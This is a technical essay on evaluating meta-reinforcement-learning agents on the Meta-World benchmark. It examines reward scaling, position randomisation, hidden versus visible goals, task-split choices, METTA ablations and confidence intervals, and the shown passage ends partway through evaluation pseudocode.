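Both agents also use rewards in training, but the size of the rewards matters less there. In McLean and colleagues' version, the training algorithms compute the advantage, which is the difference between the rewards that follow an action and a forecast of those rewards. The forecast comes from a simple linear model that is refitted to each batch of data, which keeps the advantages small even when the rewards are large. This would explain why V1 didn't hurt MAML. The explanation for RL² is plausible but not yet tested. A test would be to train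 RL² on V1 with a rescaled reward input and see whether the gap closes.

If the explanation is right, the scale of one input probably caused some of the weakness that RL² showed on unseen tasks in the first Meta-World results, rather than a limit on what an agent can learn to do with its memory. McLean and colleagues' V1 score for RL² matches the one that Yu and colleagues originally published, so the explanation would apply to both.

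In multi-task learning, every method that McLean and colleagues tested scored lower with V1 than with V2. These methods build on soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains one network to predict future rewards and another to choose actions with high predicted rewards. When the rewards for one task are hundreds of times larger than for another, a single network has difficulty predicting both. With V2, the network's prediction error was much smaller and the agent succeeded more often.

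Researchers who copied scores from earlier papers without checking the reward version could conclude that the wrong method is better. PaCo is a multi-task method that builds each task's policy from a shared set of parameters. Soft Modularization, an older method, sends each task along its own route through the modules of one network. On MT10, a set of ten tasks, Hendawy, Peters and D'Eramo's 2024 comparison lists PaCo at 85.4% and Soft Modularization at 71.8%, but PaCo was trained with the V2 reward and Soft Modularization with V1. When McLean and colleagues ran both methods on both versions, Soft Modularization scored higher each time, with 71.4% on V1 and 84.9% on V2, compared with 26.2% and 73.6% for PaCo.

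The reward version doesn't explain all the differences in scores. PaCo's new result of 73.6% is about 12 points below the 85.4% in the 2024 comparison, even though both used V2. However, an appendix to *Meta-World+* gives PaCo's published score as 71.6%, which would make the new result a close match. Either way, PaCo's apparent lead of 14 points is not good evidence that it was the better method.

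### Checking that the tasks can be solved

A score of zero on a held-out task means little if no agent could have solved the task. Yu and colleagues therefore used SAC and PPO to train separate agents on the individual tasks. This tested whether each task could be learned without sharing a network across tasks or adapting quickly. McLean and colleagues report that, with the V2 rewards, PPO reached a success rate of roughly 90% on at least 45 of the 50 tasks after 20 million steps.

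That leaves up to five tasks on which PPO fell short. The figure also partly reflects the design process, because the designers kept adding constraints to a task's reward until PPO could learn it. This was a reasonable way to remove faulty rewards, but it may have made the suite slightly easier for PPO and similar algorithms than for others.

*A Generalist Agent* (2022) gives further evidence that the tasks are solvable. The researchers trained an expert on each of the fifty tasks with another algorithm, MPO, and recorded what the experts did as they learned. They then trained a single network with 79 million parameters to imitate the recordings. Its success rate averaged 96.6% across the fifty tasks.

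Another way to check is to write a solution by hand. The Farama Foundation's *Expert Trajectories* provides a scripted policy for every task, which is a short program that moves the gripper through the steps that solve it.

These checks show that the tasks are possible, but not that an agent could learn them in a few attempts. Twenty million steps is 40,000 episodes of 500 steps, whereas McLean and colleagues gave their meta-RL agents ten episodes to adapt to a test task. The scripts also benefited from information that a meta-RL agent has to find out for itself. The person who wrote them knew what each task was, and in the foundation's example the script runs in a version of the suite where the goal is visible.

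## Randomising positions and deciding what the agent may see

Unlike those scripts, a meta-RL agent should have to work out the task and the goal's location for itself. Whether it has to depends on how the designers place the objects and which numbers they include in its observations.

### Why the positions vary

Meta-World varies the object and goal positions within every task family to prevent agents from memorising which movement goes with which position. If the door always stood in one spot on the table and the drawer in another, the object's coordinates would identify the task. An agent could learn to replay the door movement at the first spot and the drawer movement at the second. It would do perfectly in training without learning anything about how doors and drawers behave, and it would have no basis for handling a window at a third spot.

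Randomising positions was also meant to make the task families overlap. For some positions, closing a drawer is nearly the same task as pushing a block. In both, the hand moves behind an object and pushes it in a straight line to a goal, and the agent receives similar observations. An agent that trains on both has less need to store them as separate skills. With one fixed position per family, such overlap would occur only by chance.

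Random positions only prevent memorisation if the ranges of different task families overlap. If doors can stand anywhere on the left half of the table and drawers anywhere on the right, an agent can memorise which half goes with which family. Other numbers in the observation may also identify the family. A window handle is higher up than a puck wherever the window stands, and the slots for a second object contain zeros in every task that has only one. So varying the positions makes it harder for the agent to identify the family from its observation, but probably doesn't prevent it.

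Multi-task tests with the same name can differ in whether they vary the positions. According to the Farama Foundation's *Benchmark Descriptions*, MT10 and MT50 (all fifty tasks) keep the positions fixed so that they test only skill acquisition. An agent could pass this version by replaying one memorised movement per task. The foundation's scoring guide, *Evaluation*, has the agent attempt each task at 50 positions, all of which it has seen in training.

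### How the suite draws positions

The suite draws its positions before training starts. According to the Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage*, creating a benchmark in code samples the task instances for one run of an algorithm. The researcher then assigns an instance to a simulated environment with the `set_task` command. Giving the benchmark a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, reproduces the same positions. In an older copy of the code, hosted by the Spanish research centre Tecnalia, each family supplies its own range of positions, and `set_task` stores one draw and freezes it, so resetting the episode puts everything back in the same place.

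Not every task family varies in the same way. The Farama Foundation's *State Space* distinguishes tasks with one object and a goal that may move, such as reach and push, from tasks with two objects and a fixed goal, such as hammer and soccer. The early ML1 also varied less than current descriptions suggest. In a January 2020 thread preserved as Lightrun's *ML1 Tasks for Constant Goals*, Ryan Julian, one of Meta-World's authors, explained that ML1 changed only the goal and started every episode from the same conditions.

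Julian also warned that researchers could easily train an agent on too many goals by accident. In that version, every new copy of ML1 drew a fresh list of goals, so running 20 copies in parallel to save time could expose the agent to up to 1,000 goals when the benchmark allowed 50. The held-out goals would then lie much closer to goals the agent had practised, which would inflate its score. He advised researchers to check that their training data came from no more than 50 tasks. That July, a maintainer wrote that an update had fixed the problem.

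Meta-World's designers specified 50 training positions and 50 held-out positions for ML1. The foundation's documentation also gives 50 for training, but it lists 10 held-out positions in the benchmark descriptions and 40 in the scoring guide. The code probably still uses 50. *Fix ML environment registration bugs and improve meta-learning entry points*, by the contributor marcusfechner, quotes an error that appears when the software divides ML1's positions among 20 parallel simulators. The error shows three positions for a simulator where two were expected. Dividing 50 positions among 20 simulators would give some two and others three, whereas 40 would divide evenly and 10 would be too few to go round.

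Testing an agent on more positions makes its score more precise. If an agent either always succeeds or always fails at each position, and its true success rate across positions is 50%, the standard error of its measured rate is about 16 percentage points with 10 positions, 8 with 40 and 7 with 50.

The same contributor reports a more serious fault. An error in a loop made the command for creating ML1's training environments load the test positions instead, with no warning. An agent trained that way would already have practised on the test positions, so its score would still show whether it could find a hidden goal, but not whether it could handle new positions.

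### Whether positions stay put during a trial

If the goal moves after every episode, remembering where it was is useless. The foundation's guide therefore describes a procedure in which the agent adapts to one test position and then attempts that same position three more times for its score. But the pseudocode under this description, read literally, changes the position before each scored episode, so an agent that had located a hidden goal would be scored with the goal somewhere else. This is probably a mistake in the pseudocode, but anyone who copied it would be running a different test from the one described.

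AMAGO, an agent that adapts with a transformer, uses the fixed arrangement. Its Meta-World code, documented in UT Austin RPL's *amago.envs.builtin.metaworld_ml*, picks one task at random, resets it for a chosen number of attempts and logs the success of each. By contrast, in Najar and colleagues' ML10 and ML45 trials of METTA, their memory-based agent, the task family stays the same but the object and goal positions may change between episodes. The agent can reuse what it has learned about the kind of task and how the object behaves, but not where the goal was.

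### One push, with the goal shown and hidden

Mark the table in centimetres, with the puck at (0, 0) and the goal at (12, 16), which is 20 cm away. The push succeeds if the puck comes within 5 cm of the goal. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the agent already knows how to push and can work out the puck's distance from the goal from the reward. (The real reward also depends on what the hand is doing.)

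When the goal is visible, an ideal agent reads (12, 16) at the first step and pushes the puck straight there. It does the same in episode 2. Nothing from episode 1 helps it, so an agent with no memory would do just as well.

With the goal hidden, the agent reads three zeros where the goal's coordinates would be. From the first reward, it learns that the goal is 20 cm from the puck, so the goal could be anywhere on a circle around the puck. The agent pushes the puck 5 cm to the right, to (5, 0), and the distance falls to 17.5 cm. Only two points fit both distances, (12, 16) and its mirror image (12, −16). The agent then pushes the puck to (5, 5), and the distance falls to 13.0 cm. It would have risen to 22.1 cm if the goal were at (12, −16), so the agent now knows that the goal is at (12, 16) and finishes the push. In episode 2 it pushes the puck straight there from memory.

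| | Goal shown | Goal hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Episode 1 | reads the goal, pushes straight to it | makes two short test pushes, works out the goal, then pushes to it |
| Episode 2, same goal | does the same again | pushes straight to the remembered goal |
| Episode 2, new goal | reads the new goal, pushes straight to it | has to search again |

The ideal agent succeeds in every cell of this table because 500 steps leave enough time for a detour. In the left column, it needs a good pushing policy that takes the goal as an input, which multi-task training also produces. In the right column, it has to explore, infer the goal from the reward and remember it. With a sparse reward, the search would take much longer, and even an ideal agent might fail in episode 1.

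Even when the goal is hidden, an agent may be able to succeed without finding it. Suppose the possible goals fill a rectangle 20 cm long and 10 cm wide. An agent that always pushes the puck to the centre comes within 5 cm of about 39% of them. An agent that slides the puck along the middle of the rectangle from end to end passes within 5 cm of practically all of them, and Meta-World counts a success at any moment in the episode. Training may not produce such a sweep, since the reward favours staying at the goal. Still, the range of positions has to be large compared with the success threshold, and a score is easier to interpret alongside that of an agent that can't adapt.

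Hiding the goal also matters much more in some families than in others. The goal for a loose puck could be anywhere on the table, but a drawer only moves along its rails, so an agent that recognises a drawer and pulls it out has little left to search for. If the goal is fixed, as in the hammer task, the agent can learn it during training, unless the whole family is new at test time.

### Conflicting rules for ML10 and ML45

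The sources agree that the goal is hidden in ML1, but not on whether it is hidden in ML10 and ML45. McLean and colleagues write that the goal is visible in multi-task RL and zeroed out in meta-RL, and they make no exception for ML10 or ML45. The code that Tecnalia hosts suggests the same, since its environments start with a "partially observable" setting switched on. The foundation's benchmark descriptions are less clear. They explicitly rule out showing the goal in ML1, but for ML10 and ML45 they only rule out giving the agent a task label.

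Najar and colleagues hide the goal in ML1 and show it in ML10 and ML45. They call this the standard convention of their baselines, the seven earlier methods they compare with METTA. The convention can't come from the original papers on MAML, RL² and PEARL, which predate Meta-World. McLean and colleagues have since run MAML and RL² on ML10 and ML45, and by their account of meta-RL the goal was hidden. The documentation for the Meta-World code of AMAGO, another baseline, covers the repeated attempts but not whether the goal is visible. Some later implementations may well show the goal, but the whole field doesn't share this convention, so a reader can't assume it when a score is reported without a description of the observations.

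The comparison within Najar and colleagues' experiments is fair on this point, because every method got the same observations. Comparisons between METTA's score and those from other papers are less reliable, because an agent that receives the goal's three coordinates has an easier problem than one that receives zeros instead. Part of the gap between METTA's 50% and a lower published score could come from this difference.

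Showing the goal does go well with changing the positions between episodes. If the goal were hidden and also moved between episodes, the agent would have to search for it again each time, and what it learned about the family would be hard to see in the score. With the goal visible, the test measures whether the agent can work out what the object is and how to move it. This is reasonable to test because a person who gives a robot a job can often say where the object should end up, and the hard part is getting it there.

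### How METTA adapts

METTA has one memory for the current episode and another for earlier ones. The first is a small neural network that keeps learning at test time. At every step, METTA converts the current state, last action and last reward into three sets of numbers. It trains the network for one gradient step to predict the second set from the first, then feeds the third set into the network and uses the output. This stores the agent's experience in the network's weights. The technique, called test-time training, needs no success signal because the network only learns to predict part of its own input. The weights return to a learned starting point at the beginning of each episode.

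At the end of each episode, METTA saves the network's last output as a summary. In later episodes, an attention layer weights these summaries by their estimated relevance and combines them with the current output. The policy receives the result along with the current state. The rest of the agent learns by PPO during training and stays fixed at test time.

One advantage of this design is speed. The time per step hardly depends on how much experience has accumulated, whereas transformer-based agents repeatedly process their history. With episodes of 500 steps, METTA's memory takes about 2.2 milliseconds per step, while ECET, one of the transformer-based baselines, takes about 105 milliseconds with 25 episodes of history.

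Najar and colleagues trained METTA in trials of five episodes and tested it in trials of 25, all with 500 steps per episode, so the agent had to use its memory over trials five times longer than in training. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds. On the held-out families of both ML10 and ML45, METTA succeeded more than half the time, up to about 40 percentage points ahead of the other methods. Those methods ran with the default settings from their own code, and more tuning might have narrowed the gap.

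### What happened without the memory updates

Najar and colleagues tested how much METTA's learning at test time contributed by comparing the full agent with a version that doesn't update the small network during an episode but still carries summaries from one episode to the next. They ran the comparison on ML10, where the goal is visible, and on ML1 push, where it is hidden.

On ML10 the two versions did about equally well, in training and on the held-out families. On ML1 push the full agent did far better in the very first test episode, before there were any summaries to draw on. The version without updates started low and improved, but was still behind after 25 episodes. This fits the worked example, since an agent that can learn within an episode can find the goal and use it straight away, without first wasting episodes as an agent that only learns between them must.

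On ML10, the agent without updates to its small network matched the full METTA on new task families. This is surprising because that agent keeps very little record of its experience. The network has the same weights at every step, so by Najar and colleagues' equations its output depends only on the latest input. The summary of an episode then reflects little more than its last step, such as where the object ended up and what the reward was there.

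Najar and colleagues explain that on ML10 the agent mainly has to identify the task family, which is easy once it has learned the families. Their analysis of METTA's internal context partly supports this. The contexts group by task family, and those for held-out tasks lie near those for related training tasks. But elsewhere Najar and colleagues credit the updates with helping the agent adapt to new families, and the ML10 comparison doesn't support that. In these experiments, the updates help an agent find hidden information about a task, but it is still open whether they help it learn an unfamiliar kind of task.

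ML10 does require some adaptation, however. When the researchers removed the summaries but kept the updates, success on the held-out families stayed around 30%, compared with more than 50% for the full agent. The information METTA carries over from earlier episodes therefore seems to add 20 percentage points or more. That information can't be the goal, which is visible and may have moved. It may be better information about the type of object, or simply the fact that the last attempt failed.

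Even this figure does not isolate adaptation, because an agent trained without summaries may also learn a different policy. A clearer test would track one trained agent's success from the first episode to the last on each held-out family, then repeat the run with its memory erased after every episode. If the agent did nearly as well without memory of earlier episodes, most of the 50% would come from a policy that already suited the new tasks.

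With the goal visible, "take the object at this point and move it to that point" is a usable rule for a large part of the suite, whether the object is a puck, a door or a drawer. An agent that has learned this rule well from ten families will solve some instances of an eleventh at the first attempt. This is true and useful generalisation, but the agent has generalised a skill without needing to learn anything quickly. Najar and colleagues' results from swapping METTA's small network for other kinds of memory are consistent with this. All the versions learned the training tasks, but two of the alternatives, GRU and Mamba, had substantially lower success on ML10's held-out families. METTA does equally well on those families with its updates switched off, so the difference probably has more to do with what each network learned in training than with how well it remembers at test time.

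A score on ML10 with visible goals mostly reflects how well skills transfer and, to a lesser extent, memory across episodes. ML1 push with a hidden goal is a more demanding test of whether an agent can find things out by trial and error, although it stays within the task family the agent trained on. Hiding the goal in ML10 would combine the two difficulties, but a failure would be harder to interpret, because the agent might have learned to move the object well and still pushed it to the wrong place. Running the same agent on ML10 with visible and hidden goals would separate failures to move the object from failures to find the goal.

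### Images can give the task away

In Meta-World, the agent observes a list of numbers. The entries for the first object look much the same whether it is a puck or a window handle. A person would notice the difference at once, but the agent may have to touch the object to find out how it moves.

A camera image would remove most of this uncertainty. One frame shows a window on the table, so an agent trained on windows can pick the right skill before it moves. For familiar task families, the image would identify the task as the label does in multi-task training, even if the positions varied widely and the goal's coordinates were set to zero. If the simulator also drew a marker at the goal, the image would reveal the goal's position.

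Recognising a window on sight is a legitimate skill, and a robot in a real kitchen would need it. But the agent might score well through recognition alone, which changes what a good score is evidence for. The image would help less in a new family. An agent that has never seen a lever can tell from the image that the object is unfamiliar, but it may still have to push and pull the lever to find out which way it turns.

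## Choosing how many tasks to train on and which to hold out

The choice of training families matters as much as the choice of test families, because a lever task is less novel for an agent that has trained on turning faucets and dials than for one that has only pushed pucks. Most researchers use one of Meta-World's standard task sets instead of choosing the families themselves.

### The four task sets

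Yu and colleagues defined ML1, ML10 and ML45. McLean and colleagues added ML25 in 2025, mainly to save computing time. On one A100 graphics card, their multi-task runs took about 6 hours with 10 tasks, 12 hours with 25 tasks, and 25 hours with 50 tasks.

| Set | Training families | Test families | Positions per family | Strongest claim that a good score supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML1 | 1 | the same one | 50 for training, 50 others for testing | The agent can handle new positions in a family it knows |
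| ML10 | 10 | 5 others | 50 | The agent can handle five particular new families, most of them close to ones it knows |
| ML25 | 25 | not named in *Meta-World+* | 50 | As for ML10, but only once the reader knows the test families |
| ML45 | 45 | 5 others | 50 | The agent can handle five particular new families after training on nearly the whole suite |

The ML10 training list below comes from Meta-World's code. *Parameterizing Non-Parametric Meta-Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Subtask Decomposition* (Lee, Cho and Sung, 2023) shows agents attempting ML10's five test families. *A Large Recurrent Action Model* (2024) lists the whole ML45 split, and *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024) gives the same five test families for ML45.

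| Set | Training families | Test families |
|---|---|---|
| ML10 | reach, push, pick-place, door open, drawer close, button press from above, peg insert, window open, sweep, basketball | drawer open, door close, shelf place, sweep into, lever pull |
| ML45 | all 15 ML10 families, plus window close; reach, push and pick-place with a wall; button press from the front, and both button presses with a wall; peg unplug; assembly; disassemble; hammer; plate slide (four versions); handle press and handle pull (two versions each); stick push; stick pull; soccer; faucet open and close; coffee push, pull and button; pick out of hole; push back; dial turn | bin picking, box close, door lock, door unlock, insert hand |

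### How close the test families are to the training families

Yu and colleagues chose training families that resemble the test families, so an agent's score measures how well it transfers skills to tasks that people picked as suitable for transfer. Transferring skills to such tasks is easier than handling whatever task comes next.

Yu and colleagues don't say which training family goes with which test family, so the pairs below are a judgement, based partly on the Farama Foundation's one-line task descriptions.

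| ML10 test family | Nearest training family | What carries over | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer open | drawer close | the same drawer on the same rails | pulling the handle instead of pushing it |
| Door close | door open | the same door on the same hinge | moving it the other way |
| Shelf place | pick-place | gripping, lifting and carrying an object | putting it down on a shelf |
| Sweep into | sweep | pushing an object across the table | aiming for a hole instead of the table's edge |
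| Lever pull | door open | moving a part around a joint | the part turns downwards, through 90 degrees |

*Hierarchical Transformers are Efficient Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (2024) describes the ML10 test tasks as related to the training tasks but requiring operations the agent has not seen, such as opening a drawer after learning to close one. Opening a drawer is new to the agent, but it only combines the door-opening and drawer-closing skills the agent has already practised.

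Lee and colleagues break the pick-place task into "grip object" and "place object", and the sweep-into task into "grip object" and "push object". They still call the differences between Meta-World's tasks "non-parametric", but advise readers to think of their work as generalisation by composition. McLean and colleagues likewise say that ML10 and ML45 require an agent to learn general skills and then combine them in new ways.

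Most of ML10 seems to measure recombination, but some of it may only measure the reuse of a single training skill. If the agent can see the goal, it may be able to close a door just by pushing the handle towards the goal, as it would push a puck. A simple control would be to train a separate specialist on each of the ten training families and run all ten on the five test families without adaptation. If the pushing specialist closes the door half the time, a meta-RL agent's 50% success rate on that family is not evidence of recombination or fast learning.

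Of the five test families in ML10, lever pull is the best candidate for a newer skill, since no other part in the benchmark rotates in a vertical plane. But an agent that has pressed a button from above and swung a door open has practised pushing down and following a hinge. None of the test families requires a kind of contact that is missing from training, such as twisting an object between the fingers, which the arm can't do because its wrist doesn't turn.

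ML45's test families resemble its training families even more closely. The foundation describes locking a door as turning the lock clockwise, and turning off a faucet as turning the faucet clockwise. Unlocking the door similarly matches turning the faucet on. Bin picking resembles pick-place, inserting the hand into a hole resembles reaching, and placing a lid on a box resembles placing a nut on a peg. A larger training set therefore gives the agent more practice and is also more likely to contain a near-copy of the test task.

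### Why ML10 and ML45 can't be compared directly

In Yu and colleagues' experiments, MAML succeeded on 31.6% of ML10's test tasks and 39.9% of ML45's, while RL²'s score fell from 35.8% to 33.3%. Neither comparison isolates the effect of ML45's 35 extra training families, because the two test sets have no family in common. MAML may have scored higher on ML45 only because ML45's test tasks, such as locking a door, are easier than ML10's, such as pulling a lever.

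Scoring the ML45 agent on ML10's test families would not help, because all five are in ML45's training set. For example, ML10 holds out lever pulling for testing, but the ML45 agent has already trained on it.

The amount of training data also differed between ML10 and ML45. Yu and colleagues gave MAML 10 episodes per task for each update on ML10 and 20 on ML45, so on ML45 it had twice as much data for estimating how to adapt to each task. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (You and Kurniawati, 2025) trained its agent for 20 million steps on ML10 and 50 million on ML45, which is 2 million steps per family on ML10 but only about 1.1 million on ML45.

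### Did more training tasks help?

McLean and colleagues trained MAML on ML10, ML25 and ML45 and found that it performed about equally well at every size. (They presumably measured success on the test families, as in their other meta-RL plots.)

The 25-task training set, ML25, was built from 12 tasks that multi-task training on all fifty tasks had solved and 13 that it had not. This mix of easy and hard tasks makes the set unlikely to be trivial or hopeless, but whether a task counts as solved depends on the training method. The tasks were also chosen without regard to how similar they are to each other or to the test families, which was the main consideration in choosing ML10, so ML25 differs from the other two sets in more than size.

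The flat result counts against the argument behind Meta-World, which was that training on a broad range of tasks should help an agent learn new ones. One possible explanation is that even 45 families are too few. If manipulation tasks differ in hundreds of ways, increasing the number of families from 10 to 45 may leave most of those ways uncovered, and the benefit might appear only with far more families. McLean and colleagues lean towards this explanation, describing ML10 and ML45 as having relatively few kinds of task and calling for a wider distribution. But it does not easily account for the faucet tasks. An agent trained on ML45 has practised turning faucets clockwise and anticlockwise, which should give it some advantage on locks even if 45 families are too few for anything more general.

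MAML may also have learned too little from its training tasks. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, it succeeded on only 44.4% of them in ML10 and 40.7% in ML45. An agent that fails at most of its training tasks is unlikely to benefit from more families. For every set size, the network had two layers of 128 units, which is small for 45 families. MAML also adapted with a single gradient step of size 0.0001, so its policy may have barely changed. If so, its score on a new family mostly measures how well its starting policy works there.

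RL²'s results suggest that learning the training tasks isn't enough either. RL² did much better than MAML on the training tasks, reaching 86.9% on ML10's and 70% on ML45's, but their test scores were close.

The different test sets could also keep the score flat by themselves. Suppose training on 45 families raises success on any given new task by 15 percentage points, but ML45's test families are hard enough to lower it by the same amount. The score would not change even though the extra training had helped. Poor training is the explanation with the most direct evidence, but while the test sets differ, we can't tell from the result whether training on more families helps.

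### An experiment that would isolate the number of tasks

A better experiment would test every agent on the same families and use training sets that each contain the previous one. ML45's five test families (bin picking, box close, door lock, door unlock and insert hand) would work well, because none of them is in ML10's training set and all ten of ML10's training families are also in ML45's. A researcher could train one agent on ML10's ten training families, another on those plus 15 more from ML45, and a third on all 45, then score all three on the five test families.

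Anyone who has already trained agents on ML10 and ML45 can do part of this experiment with little extra work by running the ML10 agent on ML45's test families and comparing the two agents' scores. The current software also lets users build their own training and test sets by listing task names.

If the 15 extra families in the middle set happen to include the two faucet tasks, success on the lock tasks may jump because of those two rather than the increase to 25 families. Averaging results over several random choices of the 15 would even out such accidents. To measure the effect of closely related tasks directly, the researcher could add only the two faucet tasks to the original ten and compare the result with adding two unrelated tasks.

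Experimenters also have to choose between fixing the total amount of training and fixing the amount per task family. If every agent gets 20 million steps in total, an agent trained on 45 families gets less than a quarter as much practice on each as an agent trained on ten. This comparison helps in deciding how to use a given training budget. Giving every agent 2 million steps per family is a closer test of whether variety helps, but the agent with 45 families then needs 90 million steps. Reporting both results would show whether the conclusion depends on this choice.

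A software default could also interfere with the comparison. According to marcusfechner, Meta-World's meta-learning environments run 20 simulators in parallel by default, and this can fail without warning when the families don't divide evenly among them, as happens with 25 or 45 families but not with 10. The proposed fix is to run one simulator per family unless the user chooses another number.

### Five test families are a small sample

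ML10 has five test families, so each can contribute up to 20 percentage points to the average. The 4.2-point gap between MAML and RL² is about a fifth of that.

Suppose that an agent always solves two of the five families and never solves the other three. Its score is 40%. To estimate how it would do on new families in general, treat the five as a random sample and calculate a 95% confidence interval. The standard deviation across families is

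$$s = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 60^2 + 3 \times 40^2}{5 - 1}} \approx 54.8 \text{ points},$$

because two families are 60 points above the average and three are 40 points below it. With five values, the multiplier from the $t$ distribution is 2.78, so the interval is

$$40 \pm 2.78 \times \frac{54.8}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 40 \pm 68 \text{ points}.$$

The confidence interval runs from −28% to 108%, although scores can only fall between 0% and 100%. A method designed for counts of successes and failures avoids the impossible values, but its interval still runs from about 5% to 85%. The agent could therefore fail at nearly all new tasks or solve most of them.

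Even this is optimistic, because the five families are not a random sample and most of them closely resemble training tasks. The average over all the tasks a robot arm might face could be well below the score, and no interval calculated from the five results can correct for that.

The interval would be much narrower if the agent's success rates varied less between families. With rates of 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, the average is again 40%, but the interval is only about ±20 points. A reader who sees just the average can't tell these two agents apart.

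### Why more seeds don't solve the problem

Researchers usually repeat the whole training run with several random seeds, which gives a better estimate of how the method does on these five families. It says nothing about a sixth. If $F$ is the number of test families and $S$ the number of seeds, the variance of the average score is roughly

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{\sigma_F^2}{F} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_{FS}^2}{FS}.$$

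Here $\sigma_F$ measures how much success varies between families, $\sigma_S$ how much it varies between seeds, and $\sigma_{FS}$ how much a seed's effect varies between families. Adding seeds shrinks the last two terms but not the first.

Suppose $\sigma_F$ is 55 points and $\sigma_S$ is 10, and ignore the third term. For five families, the standard error is 24.8 points with ten seeds and 24.6 with a hundred, so ten times as much computing makes almost no difference. Testing more positions within each family has the same limitation.

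If an agent solves 40% of families completely and fails at the rest, a researcher would need more than 90 test families to narrow the interval to ±10 points. Meta-World has only 50 families in total.

Comparing two agents is easier, provided that both face the same test families. The invented scores below are for agents trained on nested sets.

| Test family | Trained on 10 families | Trained on 45 families | Change |
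|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 95% | +5 |
| B | 80% | 90% | +10 |
| C | 20% | 35% | +15 |
| D | 10% | 20% | +10 |
| E | 0% | 10% | +10 |
| Average | 40% | 50% | +10 |

The interval around the first average is ±52 points because family A is so much easier than family E. The interval around the average change is only about ±4 points because every family improved by a similar amount. So five families can be enough to detect a consistent improvement, but are far too few to estimate an agent's general level of success. This is another reason to keep the test set fixed when changing the number of training tasks.

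### Rotating the test families and reporting each one

A researcher could get more test families from the same suite by rotating which ones are held out. They could divide the fifty families into ten groups of five and train ten agents, testing each on a different group left out of its training. Every family would then serve as a test family once. If the agents solved 20 of the 50, the interval around 40% would shrink from ±68 to about ±14 points. That is slightly too narrow, because any two of the agents share 40 training families and their results are not independent.

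This requires ten training runs per seed. If each run takes about as long as McLean and colleagues' 25-hour run on fifty tasks, one seed takes more than ten days on one graphics card.

Training on ML10's ten families and testing on the other forty would take less compute, because it needs only one training run. If the agent solved 40% of the test families, the interval would be about ±16 points. The result would hold only for that training set, but the test would cover the full spread from near-copies, such as reaching with a wall in the way, to tasks that involve tools. Plotting success against each test family's similarity to its nearest training family would show how far the agent's skills extend, which a single average can't.

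Keeping similar tasks in the same group makes the test harder and the result easier to interpret. If the groups are random, an agent tested on one of the four plate-slide tasks has usually trained on at least one of the others, and the same is true of the four door tasks. Locking a door is stronger evidence of generalisation if the agent has never trained on a door than if it has opened and closed the same door thousands of times.

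Reporting each family separately takes no extra work, and it can change which method looks best. In a comparison by You and Kurniawati on ML10 and ML45, their agent, GLiBRL, was tested against seven earlier methods. GLiBRL had the highest overall success rate on ML10, but when they ranked the methods on each family, MAML had a slightly better average rank, 2.25 against 2.50. This could happen if GLiBRL won by a wide margin on a few families and MAML did slightly better on others. For someone who needs a robot to open drawers, the drawer result is more useful than either average.

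### The same names for different splits

Some papers report results on "ML10" or "ML45" without using the standard split. *Transformers are Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (2022) introduced an easier version called ML45-Train, which scores agents on the 45 training families, because the standard test was so difficult. *CSO* (2026) also uses only those 45. It trains a single policy from 100 expert demonstrations per task and gives it instructions such as "close the drawer". These experiments are reasonable, but like other multi-task tests, they include no unseen families.

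Other differences are harder to spot. *MATE* (2026) reports results on ML10, but three of its ten families are not in the standard training set, and one of those, sweep-into, is normally held out for testing. It draws one of the ten families at random for each episode without telling the agent which, so the agent has to recognise a familiar task instead of learning an unfamiliar one. *DISC* (2026) lists fifty ML45 training tasks, including all five standard test families. Training on that list would leave no unseen Meta-World family for testing.

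Some researchers also change the number of positions within one family. *Pre-trained Language Models Improve the Few-shot Prompt Ability of Decision Transformer* (2024) uses 15 goal positions for training and 5 for testing on the reach task, following earlier work so that the results are comparable. With fewer training positions, the gaps between them are larger and the agent has to interpolate further. But five test positions are again a small sample, and there is little reason to use so few when the simulator can generate any number.

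A published score therefore needs the list of training and test families next to it. The name of the task set isn't enough.

### Generating extra training tasks

Lee and colleagues tried to widen the training set without designing new tasks by hand. Their agent, SDVT, learns to describe each task as a mixture of a few basic subtasks. In their illustration, the subtasks are placing, gripping and pushing, so pick-place is roughly (0.5, 0.5, 0) and sweep-into is roughly (0, 0.5, 0.5). The agent learns the subtasks itself, by training one network to summarise its experience as a mixture and another, the decoder, to predict rewards and movements from that summary.

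For some training episodes, SDVT draws a random mixture based on the average of the mixtures it has found so far. The decoder predicts the reward that a task with that mixture would give, and the agent trains on that reward instead of the real one. During training, SDVT also randomly hides parts of the decoder's state and action inputs, so that the decoder has to rely on the task description rather than on memorised rewards for familiar situations.

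In the slides for a doctoral defence, Lee (2023) contrasts SDVT with an earlier method that generated tasks by interpolating between known ones. Interpolation works for parametric variation, whereas SDVT recombines subtasks to imitate the differences between Meta-World's task families.

SDVT succeeded on 33.4% of the test tasks in ML10 and 31.2% in ML45. Lee and colleagues report that these rates are about 1.7 and 1.3 times the previous best, which implies earlier scores of roughly 20% and 24%. Yu and colleagues had published higher numbers for MAML and RL², but those were averages of maximum success rates, so they aren't directly comparable. The gain on ML10 is about 14 points, which is less than fully solving one more test family would add. It also combines the effects of the subtask descriptions and the generated tasks, so it doesn't show how much the generated tasks contributed.

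The generated tasks are also limited because SDVT replaces the reward but takes the objects and their movements from a real training task. It can reward an agent for doing something unusual with a drawer, which may prepare the agent to open one after learning to close it, but it can't add a lever to the table or let the agent learn how one turns. The extra tasks should therefore help more with recombining known skills than with learning how an unfamiliar object works.

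## Running the evaluation and computing the score

A success rate depends on how the researchers ran the test as well as on the agent. For example, changing the number of free attempts can change the score even if the agent and the test families stay the same.

### The procedure

Before testing a trained agent, the researcher freezes everything the outer loop has learned, such as MAML's starting parameters or the weights of RL²'s network, so that only the inner loop can adapt. The agent then faces one test position at a time. In McLean and colleagues' experiments, it gets ten unscored episodes at each position, then three scored ones. The pseudocode below follows the Farama Foundation's routine, but adds a loop over seeds and holds the position fixed during each trial.

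```
for seed in seeds:                        # 10 training runs
    agent = meta_train(seed)
    freeze(agent)                         # outer loop stops
    results = []
    for family in test_families:          # 5 in ML10 and ML45
        for position in positions:        # 40 per family
            agent.init()                  # forget the last position
            repeat 10 times:              # unscored episodes
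                run_episode(agent, learning=True)
            agent.adapt()                 # e.g. MAML's gradient step
            repeat 3 times:               # scored episodes
                results.add(1 if success at any step, else 0)
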